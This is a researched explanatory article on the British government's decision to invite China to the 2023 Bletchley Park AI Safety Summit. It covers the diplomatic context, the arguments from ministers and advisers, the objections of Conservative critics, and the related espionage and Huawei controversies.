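# China's invitation to and participation in the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park

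## What was the Bletchley Park summit, and why was China's presence in question?

The AI Safety Summit, which the British government held on 1 and 2 November 2023, was the first global summit on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It took place at Bletchley Park, the Buckinghamshire estate where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. About 150 people took part, including ministers, AI executives, academics and civil society representatives. China sent a delegation led by Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. On the first day, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in agreeing to the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on AI risk.

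British politicians disagreed over whether China should attend the summit. The government had first presented it as a project among allies, but then invited China after spending several years reducing Chinese access to British telecoms networks, nuclear power and government buildings.

### Purpose and format

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023, while in Washington for talks with President Joe Biden. The UK government promised in its press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, that "key countries, leading tech companies and researchers" would meet to agree measures to evaluate and monitor the gravest risks from AI. Concern about those risks had risen quickly. In May Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and a week before the announcement dozens of experts had likened the danger from AI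 to that of pandemics and nuclear weapons.

The government published no guest list in June, but its press release suggested that it would invite allies. Sunak was to stress in Washington "the importance of likeminded allies and companies", and he promised that Britain would "stand together with our allies". The release mentioned China only once, as one of the two countries ahead of Britain in AI. By 24 August the wording had changed slightly. In *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, the government named the venue and said that two representatives of the prime minister, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, would prepare the talks and "rally leading AI nations and experts". That description fitted China better than the June wording had, but it did not commit the government to inviting China.

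The summit was about "frontier AI", which the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* defined as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the ...". This definition sets no fixed level of ability, so the frontier moves whenever someone builds a better model. In the autumn of 2023, the obvious example was OpenAI's GPT-4. The government also allowed the summit to cover some narrow systems, built for a single task, whose capabilities could be dangerous.

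Officials picked out two kinds of risk. The first was misuse, such as using an AI model to help mount a biological or cyber attack, and the second was loss of control over advanced systems that their makers want to keep aligned with human intentions. Officials planned to leave misinformation, bias and mass automation mainly to existing international bodies and national governments, although the final programme included one roundtable on them. The government wrote of combating misuse "by non-state actors", and military uses of AI were never a main subject. Rival governments could share this agenda more easily because it focused on dangers they all faced and largely left out the threats they might pose to one another.

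The government set five objectives on 4 September:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need for action
- a process for continuing international collaboration, including support for national and international frameworks
- appropriate safety measures for individual organisations to take
- areas for joint research, including the evaluation of models and new standards
- a demonstration of how safe AI could serve good ends globally.

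None of these called for a treaty or a regulator. The summit was meant to start a conversation that governments had not yet had, and later hosts would continue it.

The UK government's programme, published on 16 October, said the first day would open with a plenary including remarks from "nations at the frontier of AI development". Delegates would then divide among four roundtables on risks (misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and effects on society) and four more on what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. A panel on AI in education would close the day. On the second day, Sunak would convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts" while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, met ministers from other countries. The programme did not list the governments in Sunak's group, so a country relying on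 it could accept an invitation without knowing which of the two meetings it would attend.

### China's standing in AI

China's AI industry made it an obvious candidate for such a meeting. Large companies such as Alibaba and younger ones such as Zhipu AI were training their own general-purpose models. The Chinese state had also regulated AI early. Its interim rules for generative AI services took effect in August 2023, when Britain had a white paper and the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists China's governance framework, alongside British, European and American ones, among the measures that participants presented.

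China's best models were nevertheless well behind the American ones. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of its annual AI Index, the leading American models at the end of 2023 outscored the leading Chinese ones by 17.5 percentage points on MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects, and by 13.5 points on MMMU, which combines text and images. The gap was 24.3 points on MATH, a mathematics test, and 31.6 points on HumanEval, a programming test. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

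These figures could support arguments both for and against inviting China. A sceptic could argue that a summit about the frontier did not strictly need a country that had not reached it. But a lag of some months is short for diplomacy, and any safety practice adopted only by Western developers would soon have failed to cover some capable models. The gap shrank fast. Stanford HAI put it at 0.3 points on MMLU and 3.7 on HumanEval by the end of 2024, and Business Today reported in *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) that the gap was "effectively closed" according to the 2026 edition of the index. Epoch AI's measure is less favourable to China, but neither source suggests that the 2023 gap would last.

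Another difficulty was that Western governments did much of their joint work on AI in bodies that China did not belong to. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, had taken up AI at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, had its own AI principles, and the Global Partnership on AI brought together governments that had endorsed them. In June, Sunak's government said the summit would build on discussions in these three forums. When it set out its ambitions for the summit in September, it added the Council of Europe, the G20 and the United Nations to the list. Of these six bodies, China belonged only to the G20 and the United Nations.

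China had some part in official talks on AI. As a permanent member of the UN Security Council, it had a seat when Britain convened the council's first briefing on AI in July 2023. But it had no regular place in the smaller groups where the governments closest to the leading AI companies exchanged views. There was also some contact outside government through track two dialogues, in which non-officials from different countries discuss matters that their governments also deal with.

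### British policy towards China

The UK government had settled its general position on China in March 2023, before it announced any summit. The *Integrated Review Refresh 2023*, an update of its foreign and security policy, described China under the Communist Party as an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge". Sunak used "epoch-defining" in his foreword, and it became his usual answer when asked how Britain should view China.

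Britain's policy on China had three strands, which ministers called protect, align and engage. Under the first, Britain would strengthen its defences wherever Chinese actions threatened its people, prosperity or security. It had already passed a law to secure its 5G network, reduced Chinese involvement in civil nuclear power, widened export controls on goods and technology for military use, and started to remove surveillance equipment from government sites for fear that the Chinese state could obtain the data. Aligning meant acting with allies, because the government believed Britain had little influence over Beijing on its own. Engaging meant maintaining direct contact and trade, and cooperating "where possible" on global problems. If these aims conflicted, national security would come first.

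A long list of disputes lay behind the first strand. The government objected to China's treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, its conduct in Hong Kong, its partnership with Russia during the invasion of Ukraine, and its refusal to rule out force against Taiwan. It also noted that the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had publicly accused China of espionage and interference in Britain, and that Beijing had imposed sanctions on British parliamentarians. The sanctions made the invitation a personal matter for some members of parliament.

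Ministers could cite the government's own policy both for and against having China at the summit. The government named climate and global health as fields for cooperation with China, but not AI. It dealt with AI in a passage on the contest over digital rules, where it warned that authoritarian states were promoting "a state-led approach in multilateral bodies" and proposed to work through the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. That passage gave little reason to expect a Chinese vice minister at Bletchley Park. Yet the same paper also committed Britain to work with its "systemic competitors", because "there can be no stable international order without dialogue".

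Many Conservatives thought the whole approach too soft. The Cyprus Mail's *Russia and China threaten to create global danger and disorder, Britain says* (2023) noted that the refresh hardened the language on Beijing but still did not call China a threat, which was likely to disappoint many in Sunak's party. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, answered such critics on 25 April in a speech at Mansion House in London, *Our position on China*. He argued that summing up China in one word, such as "threat" or "partner", would be "impossible, impractical and – most importantly – unwise" (Cleverly, 2023). He also said that no significant global problem could be solved without China, citing climate change, pandemics, economic instability and nuclear proliferation. He did not mention AI, but the same reasoning applied to it. On 19 September, Cleverly confirmed that Britain had invited China to the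 summit. The timing was poor because, as HuffPost UK reported, news had broken the week before that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which he denied.

### The American chip controls

The United States, Britain's closest ally and home to most frontier AI companies, was meanwhile tightening its restrictions on China's access to the chips used to train frontier models. It had introduced the controls on 7 October 2022, and the Commerce Department revised them on 17 October 2023, fifteen days before the summit opened. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) gives the reasons and the main changes.

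The first change concerned which chips needed a licence. Under the 2022 rules, this depended partly on a chip's interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. A manufacturer could avoid the requirement by slowing that connection while keeping most of the computing power. The new rules dropped this test and restricted any chip that exceeded either the existing performance threshold or a new threshold for "performance density", which relates computing power to chip size. Sellers of certain chips just below the limit had to notify the American government, which would decide within 25 days whether to require a licence. Chips for consumer use were exempt.

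Other changes made the controls harder to get around. A company headquartered in China now needed an American licence for controlled chips even if a subsidiary was buying them in another country. The department also extended licence requirements for advanced chips to more countries, some of which had reportedly served as transit points. It added more types of chipmaking equipment to the controls and put two Chinese developers of advanced chips, along with their subsidiaries, on its list of restricted entities.

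American officials justified the restrictions on military grounds, saying that advanced AI could speed up military planning and decisions and be used for electronic warfare and the surveillance of populations. The United States had just made it harder for China to buy the hardware for this technology, and at Bletchley Park it would discuss the technology's safety with China. The two policies were compatible, since a state may restrict a rival's capabilities and still want that rival to handle them carefully, but they gave Beijing a reason to doubt how cooperative the meeting would be.

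### Timeline, June to November 2023

- 7 June: Sunak announces the summit.
- 24 August: The government names the venue and dates, with Clifford and Black as the prime minister's representatives.
- 4 September: It publishes the five objectives, and the two representatives begin talks with other countries and with AI companies.
- 19 September: Cleverly confirms China's invitation. In a written statement to Parliament the same day, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), the government speaks of "key countries" and does not name China.
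- 25 September: The government publishes its introduction to the summit.
- 16 October: It publishes the programme.
- 17 October: The United States tightens its chip controls.
- 18 October: Xi Jinping announces the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's statement of its positions on international AI governance.
- 25 to 27 October: The British government issues a discussion paper on frontier AI, Sunak gives a speech on AI, and leading companies publish their safety policies.
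- 31 October: By this date the UK government has added a list of confirmed attendees to its introduction.
- 1 November: The summit opens, and 28 countries and the EU agree on the Bletchley Declaration.
- 2 November: Sunak convenes his smaller group. Britain issues the safety testing statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), on government testing of AI models; it names ten countries and the EU, and China is not among them. Britain also launches its AI Safety Institute. An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that studies or tests the risks of advanced AI, and the United States announces one of its own around the same time.
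- 3 November: The UK government publishes summaries of the second day's roundtables.

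## Why did the British government invite China?

The British government invited China because ministers concluded that they could not manage the risks of frontier AI, or plausibly claim to be trying, without one of the leading countries in the technology. For most of the summer of 2023, they either publicly described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries" or declined to discuss the guest list. They did not confirm China's invitation until 19 September. No internal papers on the decision have become public, so any account of it has to rely on press briefings, parliamentary answers and later comments by Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit.

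### "Like-minded countries"

When Sunak announced the summit in Washington in June, Downing Street called it an opportunity for "like-minded countries" to come together. City A.M.'s *Sunak in DC* also reported that the prime minister's spokesman, asked whether this meant an alliance against China and Russia, said no and spoke of finding out "how globally" to deal with a technology that was developing very fast. He did not say that China could attend.

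Two senior Conservatives called for China to be invited almost at once, although the invitation's loudest critics later came from the same party. On 8 June, in *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak*, Devlin (2023) quoted Tobias Ellwood, chair of the Commons defence committee, as saying that Britain should "absolutely" invite Beijing. Ellwood compared AI to nuclear power, which also needed strict international rules, and argued that the danger would cross borders if some countries stayed outside the rules from the start. Alicia Kearns, chair of the foreign affairs committee, also wanted global standards and saw a chance to learn more about China's AI capabilities and approach. Downing Street declined to comment.

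Sunak was still talking about like-minded countries in July, as he had in June. A member of the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, asked him whether the summit would be open to all nations, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose members include China and Russia. According to The Independent's *World 'a long way' from alliance on AI, Sunak says*, he replied that it would gather people "thinking about these things in a similar way". He said that an AI equivalent of the agency was a long way off and that talking first with like-minded countries was "a sensible thing". Taken at face value, this ruled China out of the first meeting, though not out of later ones.

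### Advice from outside government

Researchers had already begun to make the opposite case. Soon after the June announcement, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, held a small expert workshop on what the summit should try to achieve. The government was not involved, and the workshop followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, by Garfinkel and Heim, drew on the discussion and devoted much of its length to China.

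Several participants thought the summit might be a "unique and fleeting opportunity" to bring China into global AI governance. They argued that most other forums would probably leave China out, and that the United Nations, which included it, might struggle to make progress. They also argued that global governance would probably fail eventually without China, because irresponsible Chinese policy on AI could threaten every other state, and export controls on chips would probably only delay China's ability to build high-risk models.

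One argument for inviting China in 2023 rather than later was that it would be more likely to adopt a framework it saw as partly its own work, which it would not if the West drew up the principles first. Another was that Chinese AI policy was still open to influence but might not remain so, since Beijing was writing its own rules and taking its own positions. Fynn Heide, a GovAI scholar of Chinese AI policy, argued that the summit could influence China for the better. Garfinkel and Heim pointed out that prominent Chinese academics had signed that spring's statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

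One attendee disagreed and thought that China's presence could make the summit less productive. Garfinkel and Heim wrote that inviting China might make other governments and organisations less enthusiastic, increase disagreement among participants, and lead them to avoid some subjects with Chinese officials in the room. Smaller side meetings would ease the problem without removing it. They suggested that the government ask other likely participants how they felt about China attending.

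The claim about plasticity is hard to test but has some support. China's interim rules for generative AI took effect in August, before the British government had confirmed a guest list, so Beijing was settling its domestic policy quickly. The workshop's write-up offers little evidence on whether this also made Beijing less open to foreign ideas.

In July 2023, Sir Patrick Vallance, formerly the government's chief scientific adviser, joined the calls to invite China. The National's *Rishi Sunak urged to invite China to global AI regulation summit in UK* (2023) reports that he told the Tony Blair Institute's Future of Britain conference that it was "never sensible to exclude the people who are leading in certain areas", and that China was doing important work and raising "some legitimate questions" about how to respond to AI. Vallance thought that other countries had something to learn from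 China, whereas the workshop participants had mostly hoped to influence it.

In August, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce risks from AI, told O'Callaghan that a summit with a Chinese delegation could be a "turning point" (*Rishi Sunak told success of global AI summit rests on China's attendance*). He warned that leaving China out might "make things worse", because Beijing could conclude that Britain and the West were trying to turn AI into a weapon against it.

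Some people outside government did not want China there. The legal scholar Bradford (2023) wrote that the biggest choice facing British officials was whether to invite China or to host the G7 and other countries that wanted to protect liberal democracy. *China has no place at the UK AI Safety Summit*, a post on the investor blog Air Street Press, argued for the second option. It said democracies had little to gain from involving a hostile government that had subverted international institutions, especially when the democracies had yet to agree among themselves.

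It is unclear how much any of this advice influenced the decision. Ministers later used some of the same arguments, but those arguments were common enough that officials could have reached them on their own. No public document ties a particular adviser to the invitation.

### August uncertainty and the one-day option

The government named Clifford and Jonathan Black as Sunak's representatives on 10 August. The law firm Akin's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) noted that day that the summit still had no final date or guest list. It was also unclear who in government was in charge, what the meeting was meant to produce and whether China could take part "in some form". UKTN's *China should be at UK's AI summit, says Labour's Darren Jones* (2023) reported later that month that the technology department, when asked about guests, had said only that it did "not speculate on potential invitees".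 The uncertainty confused some foreign diplomats.

On 15 September, four days before the government confirmed the invitation, reports emerged that Britain might admit Chinese officials to only one of the summit's two days. Sumability's *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies*, a brief news digest, describes a similar compromise, in which China might join policy discussions without having a central place in the diplomatic events.

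Clifford's later account suggests that this option was less of a late compromise than it seemed at the time. Six days after the summit, he told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) that the organisers had decided early to make the first day "broad and inclusive", with China fully part of it. He said they had also always intended to hold a session on the second day for like-minded countries only, but then found they had enough material for a parallel meeting of ministers from all the countries. If he was right, admitting China for one day was close to the original plan, and the later change was in China's favour. The programme the government published on 16 October included both second-day meetings. Clifford had an interest in presenting the process as orderly, since an MP had just asked him about apparent confusion over China's role, but his account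 fits the September reports.

After the summit, Clifford told Schneider in *Matt Clifford*, an interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that the government had thought from early on that an international conversation on AI governance would not be credible if it did not include China, "or at least not invite China". It is hard to say how early this was. Sunak was still defending a meeting of like-minded countries in July, and Clifford said he worked on the summit for only the ten weeks before it took place, which would put his start in the second half of August. He may have meant early in the detailed preparations, or Downing Street may have decided in June and kept quiet while it sounded out allies and Beijing. The first reading is more natural because it does not require Sunak to have given a parliamentary committee a misleading answer.

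The phrase "like-minded" outlived the change. In June it had described the whole summit, and by the autumn it described one session.

### From Cleverly's confirmation to Sunak's speech

Foreign Secretary James Cleverly said on 19 September 2023 that Britain could not keep its public safe from the risks of AI "if we exclude one of the leading ...", The Independent reported. He also restated the government's China policy, which was to protect, align and engage. Three weeks earlier, he had become the first foreign secretary in five years to visit China.

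Guernsey Press' *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* reports that journalists asked the prime minister's spokesman whether China now counted as like-minded. He avoided the word and referred them to the *Integrated Review Refresh*. He called China "an authoritarian country" and "a significant challenge", and said that Britain should engage with it only when that served the British public. He added that each country would choose its own representative, and that Clifford and Black were still discussing with China and others exactly how those countries would take part.

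Those talks were unfinished a few days later, when Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, and Cleverly defended the invitation at the UN General Assembly in New York. Dowden told the Financial Times that the government was still "working through" how China would participate. He was "totally clear about the national security implications of China", he said, but did not believe in "meaningful multilateralism without engaging with China". Cleverly said more bluntly that China would be active in AI whatever Britain did, so there was no use pretending otherwise.

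The government gave Parliament a fuller explanation on 17 October, in reply to a question an MP had tabled on the day of Cleverly's statement. The MP had asked what assessment the technology department had made of the invitation's effect on national security. UK Parliament's *China* (2023) records the reply by Paul Scully, a minister in the department. He wrote that AI was developing so fast that governments urgently needed to discuss its risks, including misuse that led to biological or cyber attacks. Those risks were "inherently international in nature", and Britain could not keep its public safe if it excluded a leading AI nation. The government had "therefore determined that it is in our national interest to invite China". Scully gave clear reasons for the invitation, but he did not describe a security assessment or say whether the department had made one.

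Clifford published his own case shortly before the summit in *Britain can become a leader in AI safety*, an article in The House. He wrote that there was no shared understanding of frontier risks, and that because AI did not stop at borders, the conversation had to be "truly global" and include "some countries with whom we have profound differences", though he did not name China. He hoped the summit would begin a conversation and shape the international agenda for some years.

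In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak (2023) took public responsibility for inviting China. He acknowledged that some people thought he should have excluded it, but said there could be no serious strategy for AI "without at least trying to engage all of ...". He said that inviting China was perhaps the harder choice, but the correct one.

Sunak told reporters that he could not be completely certain China would attend. Newswav's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* also quoted him calling the invitation "very consistent" with British foreign policy. That morning, Dowden had told BBC radio that China had accepted and that "we do expect them to come", though ministers would wait to see who arrived, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023).

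### The government's argument

Ministers and officials put the case in different words, but most of their statements share a structure that Scully's answer makes easiest to see:

1. The gravest risks of frontier AI cross borders, so no country can protect its people from them alone.
2. China is one of the leading AI powers, so an approach to safety that leaves it out will miss an important source of risk.
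3. Britain can engage with China where its national interest requires this, without trusting the Chinese government or lowering its own defences.
4. Britain therefore had good reason to invite China to the summit and to encourage a common approach there.

The first premise is strong for the main dangers on the agenda. If someone used an AI model to help create a pandemic, the disease would spread regardless of where the model came from. The premise is weaker for harms such as bias in public services, which a government can largely deal with under its own laws, but these were only a small part of the programme.

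The second premise depends on what "leading" means. The government itself ranked China ahead of Britain, so China easily qualified. The argument required only that Chinese developers would soon be able to build models dangerous enough to worry about, even if American models were still better. This was very likely, since Chinese models were only some months behind.

Ministers said least about why China should attend the first meeting. Even if any lasting solution had to include China, a group of allies could have agreed among themselves first and then approached Beijing, which was roughly what Sunak had proposed in July. To justify inviting China from the start, the government needed a reason not to wait. GovAI's workshop had supplied one in its point about plasticity, and Tegmark another in his warning about how Beijing would interpret not being invited. Neither reason appears in the statements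 by Cleverly, Scully or Sunak.

Clifford gave a reason of this kind, but only after the summit. He told Schneider that in November 2023 China "felt very behind" and the American export controls seemed to be working, which made China readier to talk, though this moment may have been brief. Chinese confidence recovered within months, and he doubted that a later summit would have achieved as much, though he wondered whether this was too pessimistic. GovAI's participants had also thought the opportunity would be brief, but they expected it to end as Chinese policy hardened, whereas Clifford thought it depended on how China saw its technological position. His account is partly hindsight and should not count as evidence of what ministers were thinking in September.

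The third premise, that engagement need not mean trust, was the most politically useful because it let the spokesman call China authoritarian and defend its invitation in the same reply. Analysts at Chatham House, a foreign policy institute, thought the position was consistent. In *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), published two days before the summit, they wrote that the invitation might look contradictory after Britain had warned about Chinese cyberattacks and excluded Huawei, the telecoms company, from 5G. But the *Integrated Review Refresh* had left room for "open, constructive and predictable relations" if China's own choices allowed them.

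The summit's design put this premise into practice. Clifford described two layers to Schneider, a global one that the organisers had always expected to be "thin" and a thicker one among Western countries. China's place in the global layer did not entitle it to anything in the Western one. This limited both the risk to Britain of inviting China and what the invitation could accomplish.

Officials also differed over how much they expected from the invitation. Sunak spoke of "at least trying", which the government could do by sending the invitation, whatever Beijing did next. Cleverly made the stronger claim that the public could not be safe if Britain excluded China. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, went further still. In City A.M.'s *UK minister*, published in the week of the summit, he said that the world could not have one method of ensuring safety in China and another everywhere else,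 because "that would not be safe". Clifford, who knew the negotiations best, was less hopeful. He told MPs that China was unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime as Western countries, although the standards of the two regimes might converge. That would at best partly achieve what Camrose wanted.

Chatham House suggested that Britain also invited China for prestige. Britain wanted to be a global leader in AI regulation and a technology "superpower", and China's presence would make the summit look more important, particularly as several G7 leaders were expected to stay away. No minister endorsed this explanation, but it is compatible with the official one. Chatham House also thought that Britain probably wanted China in a new international research body. In his speech, Sunak did propose an expert panel, with members nominated by the attending countries and organisations, to report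 on the state of AI science.

### Disagreement in government and Labour's position

No reports of a dispute between departments over the invitation have come to light. The Foreign Office, the technology department and Downing Street all defended it in similar language, which shows that they had agreed on a public line by late September, though it doesn't show how easily they agreed. The security agencies' advice is unknown. Clifford conceded to Schneider that the idea was "not universally popular" in Britain or in Sunak's party, but did not mention opposition from officials.

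Labour's most explicit support for inviting China came from Darren Jones, a backbencher who chaired the business and trade committee. He wrote in UKTN on 21 August that China "ought to be" at the summit. He expected tension between the US and China to keep military AI off the agenda, and doubted that the US would accept a regulator with power over American companies. He instead proposed a "club of the most advanced AI nations" modelled on the G7, with China as a member, and argued that the summit would succeed only if countries at least agreed to set one up.

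In October, Alex Davies-Jones, a shadow technology minister, complained in PoliticsHome's *Labour "Left In The Dark" On Global AI Safety Summit* that the government had told Labour nothing about the event. Peter Kyle, the shadow technology secretary, confirmed that the front bench had not been invited. Neither took a position in the article on China's invitation.

### What the allies thought

There is less evidence about the views of Britain's allies. Sumability's digest says that Britain was considering involving China despite resistance from the United States, Japan and the European Union, and that it needed a way to include Beijing without upsetting them. It does not say who objected, how strongly or on what grounds. No public statement by the Japanese government or the European Commission for or against the invitation has surfaced, so the claim that Japan and the European Union resisted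 rests on this one second-hand account.

American views are slightly better documented, but the two pieces of evidence conflict. Best of AI's *White House backs up U.K. decision to invite China to AI summit* (2023), another news digest, reports that Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's chief science adviser, supported the decision at a Washington Post event and stressed the need for global dialogue on AI. The digest is dated 26 October, more than five weeks after Britain announced the invitation and nine days after Washington tightened its chip controls. The administration may have dropped earlier objections, or some of its officials may never have shared them. A public rebuke would also have embarrassed a close ally a week before its summit, so Prabhakar's support is weak evidence of what American officials had told London in private over the summer.

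The session for like-minded countries would have addressed at least some of the allies' concerns. Clifford described it to MPs as a meeting of governments with "aligned values and long-standing security co-operation". Japan, the United States and the EU could discuss testing AI models there without Chinese officials present.

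## What did British lawmakers object to, and how were they answered?

The restricted session may have reassured Britain's allies, but it did not satisfy all British lawmakers. The best-known critics, the Conservative backbenchers Sir Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, and Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wanted the government to exclude China altogether. Ministers refused, giving mostly general reasons, and some of the better replies to the critics came from analysts and commentators.

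### The critics and the hawks who disagreed with them

Duncan Smith objected before the government had confirmed the invitation, saying in an interview on 11 September 2023 that China should not be at the summit (Channel 4 News' *‘I don’t believe [China] should be at the AI summit’* (2023)). At about the same time he told the Daily Mail that China was not part of the "free world" and that "engaging with them only makes us look weak", according to HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row*. By late October he was calling the invitation "astonishing" and saying that the government's stance "smells of appeasement" (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*).

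Duncan Smith was one of the parliamentarians whom Beijing had sanctioned, but he told PoliticsHome that he had no "problem" with engagement if Britain acted "from a position of strength" and first warned Beijing that it would block hostile activity.

On 26 October, six days before the summit, Truss posted on X a letter asking Sunak to reconsider China's invitation and urging him to work with allies instead. City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* gives most of the text. She was "deeply disturbed" that Britain would welcome representatives of a state that had "used and abused technology to aid its oppression of millions". Beijing, she wrote, saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She added that "no reasonable person" expected China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit, given its "cavalier attitude to international law".

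Truss's letter continued an older argument. She had been preparing to label China a "threat" when she lost office, and Sunak had since chosen the milder "epoch-defining challenge". The letter appeared after Sunak's speech at the Royal Society that morning, so when he defended the invitation there, he was answering earlier critics rather than Truss.

Criticism in Parliament was quieter. One MP asked whether the government had invited BGI Group, a Chinese genomics company, or any firm linked to it. The minister Paul Scully replied on 23 October that the summit would have only about 100 participants and that the government had "actively considered national security" in choosing them (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He did not say whether BGI had been invited.

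Some Conservatives with hawkish views on China supported the invitation. Bob Seely, a member of the foreign affairs committee, is the clearest example. He had called in September for Britain to engage with China in "an increasingly robust way" (Hansard, *Security Update Debate*, 2023). In October he told Forrest and Devlin that the invitation was "broadly good news". He saw a risk that China would "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing", but he did not want to shut it out before the conversation had begun.

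Others had also argued in June for including China. Greg Clark, chair of the science committee, spoke in the Commons that month of cooperation among like-minded countries, and David Davis, a former cabinet minister, told him that leaving China out would make the effort "a futile exercise". Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records Clark's answer that it should be a global initiative, with like-minded nations working together on security. Alicia Kearns, who called for China's inclusion the same month, was also a critic of Beijing. She chaired the China Research Group, a body of Conservative MPs whose former director was by September at the centre of an espionage investigation.

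### The espionage case

On 11 September the Speaker of the Commons told MPs that police had arrested two men in March on suspicion of espionage-related offences. Newspapers had reported the arrests the day before. According to Hansard (2023), both men were on bail until early October. One, a parliamentary researcher, said he was "completely innocent".

Duncan Smith spoke in the Commons of "a potential espionage cell operating in and around Westminster". He asked whether Cleverly had known of the investigation before visiting Beijing in August, and why ministers would not call China a threat. Dowden declined to discuss what intelligence had reached ministers (Hansard, *Security Update*, 2023). Sunak told MPs the same afternoon that he had just met China's premier, Li Qiang, at the G20 summit in Delhi and had been "emphatic" that actions to undermine British democracy were unacceptable.

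The reports that China might attend for only one day appeared four days later. The idea of a partial invitation was older than the news of the arrests, which makes it less likely that the arrests caused the change. Bloomberg (2023) had reported in August that officials were already debating whether to include China. At the end of that month, before the arrests became public, Clark proposed inviting China but, as PoliticsHome reported, leaving it out of discussions on national security. Clifford also recalled that a session without China was always planned. The news of the arrests may still have made a partial invitation easier to defend.

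In April 2024, prosecutors charged Christopher Cash, the former researcher, and Christopher Berry, a teacher who had worked in China, under the Official Secrets Act 1911. They accused the two men of passing sensitive information to a Chinese intelligence agent, which both denied.

The case never reached trial. On 15 September 2025, a month before the trial was due to begin, the prosecutor told the Old Bailey that the evidence no longer met the required threshold. Tobin and Holden reported for Reuters that he said, "We simply cannot continue to prosecute." Both men were acquitted, according to Computer Weekly. China had dismissed the charges as a "self-staged political farce", according to Sky News' *Prosecutors drop charges against two men accused of spying for China* (2025).

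The prosecution had run into the same wording problem that Duncan Smith raised in 2023. The director of public prosecutions said his service had sought evidence from the government "over many months" without getting enough. City AM's *Former CPS top lawyer* reported that the missing evidence concerned whether Britain had labelled China a threat. A parliamentary committee that examined the collapse found the process "shambolic" at times but saw no evidence of a coordinated high-level effort to stop the prosecution (Dunton, 2025, *Probe into China spy trial collapse finds ‘shambolic’ processes in government*).

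The case therefore supports critics of the invitation much less than it seemed to in September 2023. No court found that either man had spied, and nothing in the allegations concerned the summit. But worries about Chinese espionage did not depend on this case, since MI5 had publicly warned of attempts to influence Parliament 20 months before the arrests became known.

### The Huawei comparison

Truss's letter cited Dowden's own decision, as digital secretary in 2020, to order the removal of Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G networks. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023) quotes her view that this was "the correct call then" and should have guided the choice of guests for Bletchley Park.

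Britain had reached that decision slowly. Early in 2020 the government was ready to give Huawei a part in the 5G network. Lord Alton, an independent peer whom Beijing had also sanctioned, told the House of Lords on 19 October 2023 that ministers changed course only because of amendments in the Lords, a rebellion in the Commons and pressure from the United States, Australia and other allies. He added that the delay had cost Britain "significant sums of money" and damaged its reputation (Alton, 2023, *House of Lords Debate on the Intelligence and Security Committee report*). He did not mention the summit, but anyone who accepted his account could conclude that ministers tended to trust China and later regret it.

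The comparison with Chinese suppliers of phone network equipment is weak on security. Such a supplier gains a lasting place in a system the whole country relies on, and removing it takes years, whereas a delegation at a two-day conference has no such access and the host need not invite it again. Truss had a better point about consistency, because it was fair to ask why a government that did not trust Chinese companies with its phone networks would trust the Chinese state's word on AI.

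Dowden had already answered on 11 September, weeks before the letter. He listed the Huawei decision and a ban on TikTok on official devices among the government's defensive measures, then said that cutting off all engagement with China was not "a realistic position". In his view, Britain could talk to Beijing because it had taken such precautions. In Hansard's *Security Update* (2023), he applied this argument to China policy in general, but it fits the summit well.

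### Would China keep its word?

Alton's speech contained the best evidence for Truss's claim that Beijing would ignore whatever it signed. He accused China of dismantling Hong Kong's freedoms "in total breach" of the Sino-British Joint Declaration, a binding treaty with Britain. Beijing rejects the charge. If China had broken that treaty, its signature on a non-binding statement was little guarantee that it would comply.

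The form of the summit limited the damage China could do by acting in bad faith. The Bletchley Declaration was not legally binding, and Britain gave up nothing in return for China's signature. A broken promise would have mattered more in the testing of AI models before release, which Britain discussed without China. Clifford explained in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) that China was left out of those discussions partly for jurisdictional reasons, because Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western ones did not serve customers inside it. Aaron Bell, a Conservative on the committee who thought the invitation "sensible", pointed out that this could change.

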